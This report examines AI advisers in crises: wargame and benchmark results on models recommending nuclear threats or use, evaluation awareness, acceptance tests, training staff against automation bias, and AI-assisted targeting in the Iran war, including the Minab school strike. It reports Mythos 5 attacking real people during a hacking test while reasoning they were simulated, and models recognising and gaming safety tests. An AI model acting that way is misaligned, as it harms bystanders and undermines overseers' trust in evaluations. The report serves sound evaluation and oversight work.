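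The results support the earlier finding that the models are unpredictable. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of prompts. For 24% of prompts, it recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. The best model on this measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still did this for 13%. Its greater consistency did not mean more restraint, since it also recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model.

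Wording had a more uneven effect. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences warning that the state's survival was at risk and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike, the rate of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models. The choice of state mattered more. Averaged across models, the rate was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the states' real doctrines. Touchent found that some models also recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

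Later results on nuclear use differ from the earlier ones. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons every time it had a deadline. In the benchmark, each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its escalation answers, though threats were more common, at 8% to 22%.

### From playing a leader to advising one

The gap between those two results is a reason not to treat a model's behavior in a game as a forecast of the advice it would give. Payne's models played leaders, with an opponent, a score and a personality to act out, and their choices took effect at once. An adviser answers a question, and somebody else decides. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies and recommended nuclear use much less often when it answered single questions. The scenarios also differed in many other ways, so the change of role may explain only part of the difference.

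The format may also partly explain the missing concessions. Jensen and colleagues reran some prompts with an extra option, "None of the above", and let the models write their own recommendation. On arms control, models chose that option in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. So models can propose a bargain when the format allows it. A planning staff that gives its software a fixed list of options should check what the list omits.

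Still, the games can help testers decide what to check. A model that never concedes in the games might also leave concessions off the list of options it gives a minister, and a busy minister may not add them. Testers can check this by running the same crisis with the model as adviser and looking at all the options it offers, as well as the one it ranks first. Researchers use separate experiments on people to study how officials respond to such lists.

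Another objection is that nothing was at stake, so the models may have treated the crisis as fiction. Human experts in a wargame also know that nothing is at stake, but a language model can also mistake reality for fiction. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

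They advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Hacking is very different from advising a cabinet, and Mythos 5 was not in Payne's tournament. But bad behaviour in a game is harder to dismiss if the model may reason the same way in a real crisis.

### When a model recognises a test

A test is useful only if the software behaves in roughly the same way afterwards, but models increasingly notice that they may be in a test. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Buying a model from another country does not avoid this problem.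 *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months.

The 96% figure measures only how often the thought came up, and the thought may not have changed what the model did. There is less evidence on whether it did, and that evidence is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had barely affected the previous version. Peralice spent a few days on this one task and calls the work tentative.

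*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, reports the opposite bias. All six models studied behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially, for better or worse depending on whether the description was correct. A model that guesses the test's purpose wrongly may therefore fail a test of something it does well in practice.

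A buyer cannot simply mark down test results, because they may be too harsh rather than too flattering, and the size of the error is usually unknown. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) raises this problem about Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but gave little indication of whether the choices became better or worse.

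Crisis tests are probably easy for a model to recognise, since a standoff between "State Alpha" and "State Beta" does not look like real intelligence traffic. Searching the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test helps a little, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. More realistic inputs help more, and so does running the software on live data for some weeks while staff work without seeing its advice. Those weeks will mostly be quiet, so testers should also add invented emergencies to a copy of the live feed and keep that copy away from anyone who might mistake them for real.

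### An acceptance test

An institution could run the following test on a system before letting it recommend anything in a crisis. The pass marks are a matter of judgement, and an institution that faces more dangerous decisions should raise them. Testers should use the complete system, with the instructions and documents that staff will use, because these can change how the underlying model behaves.

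| What to run | Pass mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 300 new crisis cases with answers that experts agreed beforehand | No error that would endanger lives, and fewer errors than staff make without the software | If staff do as well alone, the software adds risk for nothing |
| 50 of the cases again, with a deadline that should not affect the answer | No move to a more forceful or less reversible action | A model that is calm without a deadline may not stay calm with one |
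| 50 cases in three wordings, ten runs of each, options in random order | The same action in all 30 runs for at least 48 cases | Advice should not depend on who typed the question or on luck |
| 50 cases with one essential input frozen or removed | The system names the faulty input every time and makes no firm recommendation | Officials may have no other way to notice, and a simple check of time stamps catches much of this |
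| The 300 cases again, first with a line calling them a test, then with one naming what the test measures | The error rate moves by no more than five percentage points | A larger change means that test results are a poor guide to real use |

If the true rate of dangerous errors were 1%, the software would get through 300 test cases without one only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). A clean result therefore makes a rate above 1% unlikely, but it does not show that the rate is zero. At a 1% rate, a city that asks for 100 recommendations during a flood could still expect one dangerous error, so a person has to keep checking them.

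Repeated runs work the same way. If a model gives a reckless answer one time in ten, there is a 59% chance that the answer won't appear in five runs, but only a 4% chance that it won't appear in 30. The five-point limit in the last row allows for chance, because two runs can differ by that much with 300 cases and an error rate near 10%.

None of the eight models that Jensen and colleagues tested would have come close to the consistency threshold. Even the most consistent model gave the same answer across five runs on only 72% of escalation prompts. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, and the same models might do much better on decisions about road closures. A system can therefore pass for some decisions and not others, and the institution can restrict it to gathering evidence for those it fails.

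Officials should write down the pass marks before anyone sees a result, and someone other than the supplier or the unit that wants the system should choose the cases. If someone lowers a pass mark after the first run, or if most of the cases came from the supplier's own demonstration, the test is probably a formality. Officials should also check the version number, because suppliers replace models every few months and a pass applies only to the version tested. The contract should require notice of any change and leave time to run the test again.

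## Training people to take good advice and reject bad

Even a system that passes an acceptance test will sometimes be wrong, so the people using it have to catch its errors without rejecting much good advice. Managers can't tell whether staff are doing this just by comparing the share of advice staff reject with the share that is wrong. If the software errs 20% of the time, an officer with no skill at telling good advice from bad could still reject 20% of its recommendations.

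### Four possible outcomes

Suppose software advises a city 200 times on whether to close a road during a flood, and it is right 160 times and wrong 40 times. There are only two options, so anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right decision. Two officers review all 200 cases, and each rejects 40 recommendations.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 156 | 128 |
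| Right advice rejected | 4 | 32 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 36 | 8 |
| Wrong advice followed | 4 | 32 |
| Share of all advice rejected | 20% | 20% |
| Correct decisions | 192 (96%) | 136 (68%) |

Officer B rejected one in five right recommendations and one in five wrong ones, as he would have by choosing at random. The city would have made 160 correct decisions by following the software every time. Officer A made 32 more than that, and Officer B made 24 fewer.

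Officer A followed 10% of the wrong advice and rejected 2.5% of the right advice, while Officer B followed 80% of the wrong advice and rejected 20% of the right advice. Trainers need both rates, because an officer can bring the first to zero by rejecting all advice, or the second to zero by accepting all of it. How trainers weigh the two rates depends on the decision, since closing a road needlessly, for example, usually does less harm than leaving open a road that floods.

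How often people reject advice doesn't show whether they can tell good advice from bad. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. They rejected 30.5% of the advice, close to the 25% that was wrong. But for every 100 recommendations, they rejected about 21 that were right and only 10 that were wrong.

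Some participants also saw explanations and separate AI verdicts based on the photographs and the technical data. They made the correct decision 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for people who saw only the overall advice, mostly because they agreed with the AI more often and it was usually right. Agreeing every time would have raised their score to 75%. They followed more of the right advice (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%). The extra information had probably not made them better at spotting errors, but a manager who saw only the overall score would have thought it had.

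### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues ran what they describe as the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took part for a little course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. To match the cadets, they used only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

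Each person used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to judge whether pictured aircraft were friendly or enemy. They first did five practice rounds with immediate feedback and no time limit, then ten test rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features partly or fully hidden.

After most answers, the person received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change the answer. The researchers described this adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through it, and decided at random whether the recommendation would be right. In some of the harder rounds nobody could check the advice against the picture, so the researchers measured errors only in the five easier rounds. They also measured them only for AI advice.

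| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice, without advice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer, from the summary of all rounds with advice | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer, from the comparison of types of advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
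| "Rejected" right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The paper gives two pairs of figures for how often cadets and the public changed their answers, and does not explain why the figures in one pair are about half those in the other. In both pairs, cadets changed their answers roughly 60% as often as the public did. The two pairs for following wrong advice are easier to reconcile. About half the advice was right, so counting only the rounds with wrong advice roughly doubles the rate. In both pairs, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

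The figures for rejecting right advice are much less useful. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. But 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44% of them, would produce about 519 rounds with advice, and the paper counts 516. The count therefore seems to include every round with advice, even those in which the cadet's first answer already matched the AI's. If so, a cadet who correctly identified an aircraft, received matching advice and kept the answer was counted as rejecting right advice. This would also explain why cadets appear to have rejected about nine in ten right recommendations, even though they did well in practice. The experiment therefore probably shows very little about algorithm aversion, though it does show something about automation bias.

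The cadets also gave more weight than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described it as well tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The public's rates were nearly the same (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust. Considering an adviser's testing is sensible in real work, but it could not help anyone in the experiment, because the well-tested adviser was no more likely to be right.

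### What might explain the cadets' results

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but they acknowledge they cannot prove it. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, which selects its students. The cadets were also much better at the task. The public scored 52%, close to what they would get by guessing between two answers, and someone who can't identify an aircraft can't tell when the advice about it is wrong.

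The researchers adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in AI, age and sex, and the gap remained. But five practice rounds are a crude test of skill, so the adjustment may not have removed all of skill's effect. People with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice once the researchers accounted for the other factors. This is some evidence against the idea that lessons about AI protected the cadets.

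Another problem is that the surveys were three years apart. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task had not changed and that most people still knew little about AI. That may be so, but the public answered before chatbots became common, and people who have since watched a chatbot invent facts might treat its advice differently. The result for cadets is also based on only 20 occasions when a cadet followed wrong advice.

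The cadets were looking at still pictures, with no superior pressing for an answer and no casualties to fear, so their results may not apply to commanders in a crisis. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving a recommendation. The results suggest that some groups resist wrong advice better than others, which gives trainers a reason to try to teach this, but the experiment doesn't show what they should teach.

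### Knowing about AI and knowing the job

The public's answers came from a larger study of 9,000 adults. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used that study to examine how people's knowledge of AI affects their reliance on it. Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience into one score. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little overrate it, and people who know a lot understand its limits.

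A one-day introduction to AI might therefore make an institution's staff trust AI more without helping them spot its errors. This is only a possibility, because the study compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course. The fall to 16% is less certain than the rise because very few people were near the top of the scale.

Moreover, people who change their answers less often do not necessarily choose better, as the two flood officers show. However, among people who had done badly in practice, nearly 70% of the changes made on AI advice were improvements if the person knew a lot about AI, compared with about 50% if they knew little. Deeper teaching about AI may well help, particularly for people who are weak at the task.

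Skill at the task itself seems to matter more. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could compare different tasks. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23.

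The average hides a large difference. When people were better than the AI at the task, adding the AI improved on both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people lowered its performance by 0.54. One research team had used the same set-up for three tasks, including these two:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

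The AI was equally accurate in both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer over the machine's. The people judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance, so they had little basis for overruling the AI.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, a review of experiments with generative AI. AI agents carry out the review and keep it up to date. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers and shows much the same pattern, with people and AI together showing a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of people alone or AI alone. The loss figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments measured the AI alone.

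These averages probably justify removing the person from some routine work where the software is better. But an institution keeps a person in a crisis partly for the rare case in which the software fails badly, and the experiments mostly measured average performance on tasks the researchers chose. An officer who makes the average slightly worse could still be worth having if she stops a disastrous strike, but the institution would need evidence other than these averages that she can do so.

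Being good at a task does not guarantee good use of advice about it, however. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, some strong teams ignored good advice, some weak teams followed bad advice, and middling teams struck the best balance. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, professional tutors still got 66% of the questions wrong, compared with 75.5% for lay people. A training course should therefore teach people to do the task and then, separately, to use advice about it.

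### Practising with planted errors

A good system makes too few mistakes for trainees to learn from. If it errs in 1% of cases, a trainee would have to work through about 2,000 recommendations to see 20 errors. Trainers can solve this by replacing some correct recommendations with wrong ones in recorded or invented cases. The best source of realistic errors is the institution's own acceptance test, which will have shown, for example, what the software recommends when a river gauge freezes.

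The evidence for planting errors is mostly indirect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The order in which people see a system's strengths and weaknesses seems to matter too. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites an experiment in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths first. A supplier's demonstration naturally shows the software at its best, so it is a poor way to start training.

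Vicente and Matute (2026) point out in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that people who see an AI fail from the start may become too reluctant to use it at all. A course could include an error among the first few cases and scatter the others unpredictably. Trainers should also say plainly that the software makes more errors in the exercise than in real use. Otherwise, trainees may return to work believing that it is wrong one time in five.

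A warning about the machine's errors is worth printing on the first page of the manual. It takes less effort than letting people encounter errors in practice, and it helps, but it can't replace practice. Vicente and Matute gave students an invented medical task in which an AI made systematic mistakes. Students who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its bad advice less than students who read that it was right 80% of the time, though the two statements are equivalent. But in another of their experiments, people who had read a warning and then worked with the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone.

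Trainers cannot tell from a handful of planted errors whether a trainee has learned to spot them. A trainee who still follows 30% of wrong advice has a 17% chance of catching all five errors in a set of five, but less than a 0.1% chance of catching all 20 in a set of 20.

### Judging before seeing the advice

In many public agencies, software gives its assessment first and an official then confirms or changes it. Prison officials in Catalonia use such a system, RisCanvi, to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) report in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that these officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time. The researchers suspected that this was partly because the officials saw the software's assessment first, since people tend to start from the first figure they see and adjust too little.

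Agudo and colleagues asked lay participants to read witness statements about criminal cases and judge whether the defendants were guilty. An invented AI also assessed each case. In the first of two experiments, it was right in two cases and wrong in the third. Some participants saw the AI's assessment first, and others had to give their own judgement before seeing it. Wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly when it came first. The researchers also describe an earlier experiment, on ingredients in food, in which people who answered before seeing the AI's advice did better when the AI was wrong, though they still followed some of its bad advice.

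People who answer first may become attached to their own answer. In another experiment that Agudo and colleagues describe, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw a program's prediction. They seldom changed their minds, perhaps partly because they knew the program was right only 68% of the time. Trainers should therefore watch whether trainees who answer first begin to reject more good advice.

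Recording the trainee's judgement also lets trainers measure aversion properly, because it shows whether the trainee disagreed with the advice at the start. Without that record, trainers may count agreement as rejection, as the West Point analysis seems to have done. The record can be as simple as one tap on "close", "keep open" or "unsure".

### Feedback on each decision

People do not always learn the right lesson from a bad result. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) analysed how 26 people played a naval game in which each side tried to protect its own aircraft carrier and damage the other side's. The player had five aircraft and made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, with 30 seconds for each one. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend the carrier, and another recommended how many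 should attack. Players saw the final score only at the end.

The timing of the defence affected the score most, and players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time. Many players, however, responded to a bad game by attacking later, a decision that mattered less, and left their defence much as it was. After heavy losses they also tended to become more cautious overall, although a riskier defence would have served them better.

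The study was small, and the researchers identified the best strategy from the games people played but did not prove it was the best. They also inferred what players blamed from how they changed their play, without analysing what the players said. Still, a crisis also involves several advisers, a chain of decisions and a result that arrives late. If people in an exercise learn only that the town flooded, they have to guess which decision caused it.

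After an exercise, trainers can review each recommendation in turn, showing what the trainee first thought, what the software advised, what the trainee did and what the right answer was. They should give as much attention to good advice the trainee rejected as to bad advice the trainee followed. If they discuss only the planted errors, trainees may conclude that rejecting advice is always smart. Parakh and Feigh recommend feedback that shows how much each decision contributed, but they did not test it, so the approach is plausible, with little direct evidence.

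### Keeping the skill to intervene

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice people need to step in when it fails. Designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the operator to take over when something goes wrong. The operator's skills fade without use, but taking over requires more skill than the job did before, because it happens only when conditions are unusual. The first operators of an automated plant can rely on what they learned by running it by hand, but their successors never had that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

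She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where the machine acts and the operator watches. A person who approves recommendations at least looks at each case, and so may keep some skill. But reading an answer is easier than working one out, and an officer who has only ever approved evacuation routes may be unable to plan one. Petrov could doubt the Soviet computer in 1983 because he had learned from other sources what a real attack should look like.

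There is some evidence that software changes how people decide after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people could do a simple classification task well without help. After working with an AI that made systematic errors, they repeated those errors when working alone. Practice without the software is therefore not enough if people have learned its mistakes. They also need correct answers from another source, such as experts or the recorded outcomes of past floods.

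It is much less clear how quickly crisis staff lose their skill and how much practice would prevent it. Vaccaro and colleagues say that their pooled results do not show how working with AI affects skill over time. An institution can check its own staff by testing them without the software and repeating the test some months later. If scores fall, it can hold practice sessions more often.

### A training programme

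The programme below combines these measures. Its numbers are judgements, and an institution should adjust them to how many cases its staff can work through properly.

| Stage | What trainees do | What trainers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the software | 50 cases by hand, with feedback after each | Whether they can do the task well enough to recognise a wrong answer |
| Learning to use advice | 100 cases with 20 planted errors, recording their own answer first | Wrong advice followed and right advice rejected |
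| Working to a deadline | 100 new cases, again with 20 errors, in the time a crisis would allow | How far both rates change, and how serious the errors are |
| Every month | 20 cases by hand | Any decline since the last session |
| Every six months, and after a major software update | 100 new cases with 20 errors | Whether people have adjusted to how the software now fails |

Trainers should look at how serious errors are, because a deadline may make errors worse without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. The AI improved their work overall, but wrong advice overturned correct estimates at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not raise this rate, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced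 experts depended less on the AI, which is another reason to begin training with the task itself.

Rejecting advice in the exercise should take no more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. If the real software requires a written reason only when someone rejects its advice, the institution would do better to change that requirement than to train people to put up with it.

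Nobody seems to have tested these measures together on crisis staff. An institution with enough people could train a randomly chosen half first, then give everyone the same test before training the other half. This would cost very little and would show whether the training caused any improvement, which the West Point experiment could not show.

The programme can fail even when its records look excellent. If nearly everyone catches every planted error, the errors may be too crude or trainees may have told each other the answers. Staff may also be alert in exercises but approve everything at work, so managers should compare their behaviour in both. It is also a bad sign if a manager can report the share of advice rejected, or the average score, but not how much wrong advice people followed. Busy units usually cancel the monthly session of working by hand first, and the software's good performance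 will make cancelling easy to justify.

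## Checking recommendations at the speed of a crisis

Even well-trained reviewers need time with each recommendation, and software can produce recommendations much faster than people can read them. An institution can work out before a crisis whether its staff will keep up by estimating how many recommendations will arrive, how many people will review them and how long a proper check takes. The American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, gives some idea of how many recommendations can arrive in a day.

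### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. The software company Palantir later developed it into the Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains how officers use it. An officer selects a target on a screen, and Maven proposes which unit should strike it, with which weapon and from which direction. From late 2024 Maven also ran Anthropic's Claude, and a commander could ask for a ranked list of the most important targets of a given type, such as missile batteries. After a strike, the system can use the damage reports to produce a new list within minutes.

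Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them during planning for the strikes on Iran, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Air Force Times reports that American forces then struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By a White House count, they struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total. Accounts differ on how many of the first day's targets came from Maven. Air Force Times reports hundreds of coordinates, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports roughly 1,000 suggested targets.

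Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Whether those decisions amount to effective oversight depends largely on how long people have to make each one. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many people reviewed the targets, so this section uses an invented example instead of real figures.

### Minutes per recommendation

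Suppose 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift and 1,000 recommendations arrive in a day. The reviewers have 240 hours between them, or 14.4 minutes for each recommendation. If two people must agree on every case, each has 7.2 minutes to review it. These figures assume that nobody takes a break and that the work arrives evenly. If 500 recommendations arrive in the first four hours, when only ten reviewers are on duty, a single reviewer has 4.8 minutes for each recommendation.

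If 2% of a day's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the list contains 20 errors. Reviewers who catch half of them leave 10, and reviewers who catch 90% leave 2. If the recommendations are for air strikes, the first group would approve strikes on eight more wrong buildings that day than the second.

An institution may be unable to add enough reviewers during a crisis. If a proper check takes half an hour, 1,000 checks take 500 hours, and the institution needs 42 people instead of 20. It can't train the other 22 in an afternoon, and there may not be enough qualified people to hire. The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that he could barely find people for targeting jobs as early as 2017.

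Putting two reviewers on each case helps only if they look at different evidence. Suppose a reviewer with 7.2 minutes catches 35% of errors. If two reviewers work independently and either can reject, they miss 42% of the errors (0.65 × 0.65), or about eight of the 20. If both read the same database entry, the second will probably miss whatever the first missed, and 13 errors will get through. One reviewer who took 14.4 minutes and caught half the errors would miss only 10.

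The institution can also limit how many recommendations it acts on. If twenty people spend half an hour on each recommendation, they can check 480 a day, so out of 1,000 the other 520 have to wait. A commander who wants to strike 1,000 fixed sites on the first day of a war would have to start the checks a little over two days earlier, which is reasonable because the commander chooses the day.

Triage means sorting the cases and giving more time to the doubtful ones. If reviewers spend 5 minutes on each of 800 cases, they have 52 minutes for each of the other 200. Suppose the short check catches 20% of errors and the long one 90%. If 15 of the 20 errors are among the 200 doubtful cases, between five and six errors get through. But staff might sort by military importance instead, which may be unrelated to where the errors are. If it is unrelated, only about four errors will be among the 200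 cases that get the long check, and about 13 will get through, compared with 10 if every case gets the same 14.4 minutes and reviewers catch half the errors.

A second machine could do the sorting. If it flagged 80% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones, it would flag 65 cases, 16 of them wrong. Reviewers could spend an hour on each flagged case and still have about 11 minutes for each of the others. The second machine must use different data, because if both programs take their facts from the same outdated database, the second is likely to pass the first one's mistakes. People may also check the unflagged cases less carefully, even though four of those would still be wrong.

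For irreversible decisions, a limit on numbers seems the soundest of these choices because it doesn't require guessing where the errors are. Triage and a second machine are useful additions once the institution has tested how well they sort recommendations.

### The cost of delay

Many officers would object that an army that waits for its reviewers will lose. Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, make this argument in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*. They expect sensors and autonomous weapons to multiply the decisions in a future war and shorten the time for each, making people a bottleneck. While one recommendation waits for review, the situation changes and the ones behind it go out of date too. An officer who had used an Israeli targeting system described the pressure: "the targets never end. You have another 36,000 waiting."

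Hill and Gerras predict that overloaded officers will improvise. They may approve recommendations in bundles, accept whatever the machine recommends, or change its settings so that fewer cases reach them. People would still appear to be in control, but the machine would in effect be making the decisions. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the steps leading to a strike and AI that controls them. Hill and Gerras describe how support can become control without anyone deciding that it should. They also conclude that weapons that kill without human approval are probably inevitable, and that a machine designed to avoid risks to people might even choose more humanely than a person would.

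Even Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which calls for urgent policy attention to military AI, accepts that faster decisions can change tactical outcomes. A mobile missile launcher may drive away within minutes, and nobody can approve each shot at a swarm of drones. An armed force would do better to openly delegate such decisions to the machine, with appropriate limits and tests, than to keep an approval step that nobody has time to perform.

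The argument is much weaker for a building. Delay can still hurt an attacker who wants to hit many buildings at once, before the enemy can move people and equipment out of them. But the attacker usually chooses when to strike, and so creates the shortage of time. Hitting the wrong target also harms the attacker's war effort, because it uses up a missile, leaves the real target standing, and can help the enemy politically for months. After the strike on a school in Minab, Iran's delegation to the truce talks named itself "Minab 168", using the death toll that state media had given.

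### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Staff had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties, has named 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger.

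Anyone with access to satellite images can confirm part of what went wrong. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report from March (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore), compared satellite images from several years. In 2013 the school building and an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base shared one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them, and the school had its own entrance. In December 2025, about two months before the strike, dozens of people were apparently playing in the courtyard. The New York Times (2026) also found a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The school had a website and was active on social media.

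The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, and Cooper has said only that the incident "correlated" with American strikes. But the evidence against the United States is strong. A verified video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next door, and no other country in the war uses Tomahawks. Officials told The New York Times in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The Pentagon had not published the inquiry's findings by late October, so most of what the public knows about the causes comes from anonymous officials.

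### How the error got through

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, each with an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that either the DIA itself or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for the Minab entry, which labelled the school building as a military target. One of the Post's sources said that officials had identified the building as a factory, and another did not know whether they had confused it with a nearby arms depot.

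An intelligence analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not linked to the target database, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. An American official similarly said in Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* that the discovery was not widely enough known across the agencies. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry in the database.

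Intelligence officers are supposed to check old DIA data against fresh material from the agency that handles satellite imagery. In July, CNN reported that the databases had contained warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, repeats the central claim that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) explains that the warnings were alerts inside the platform staff use to develop targets, and that analysts could not update everything before the attack began.

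Nobody outside the military seems to know how many targets carried such an alert. If most of them did, a commander could hardly have used it to decide which ones to worry about, and the only safe response would have been to postpone much of the list. That would help explain the decision to go ahead, but it would do little to justify it.

The Pentagon had also cut staff who worked to protect civilians. Wes Bryant, who worked at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 2024, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the office's work on updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. At Central Command, the team that assessed civilian casualties went from ten people to one. Reports disagree on the timing. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) dates the end of the wider programme to 2025, while Air Force Times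 puts the staff cuts in February 2026. The entry had already been out of date for years, so the cuts did not cause the error, but they removed people who might have caught it. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises a September Bloomberg investigation.

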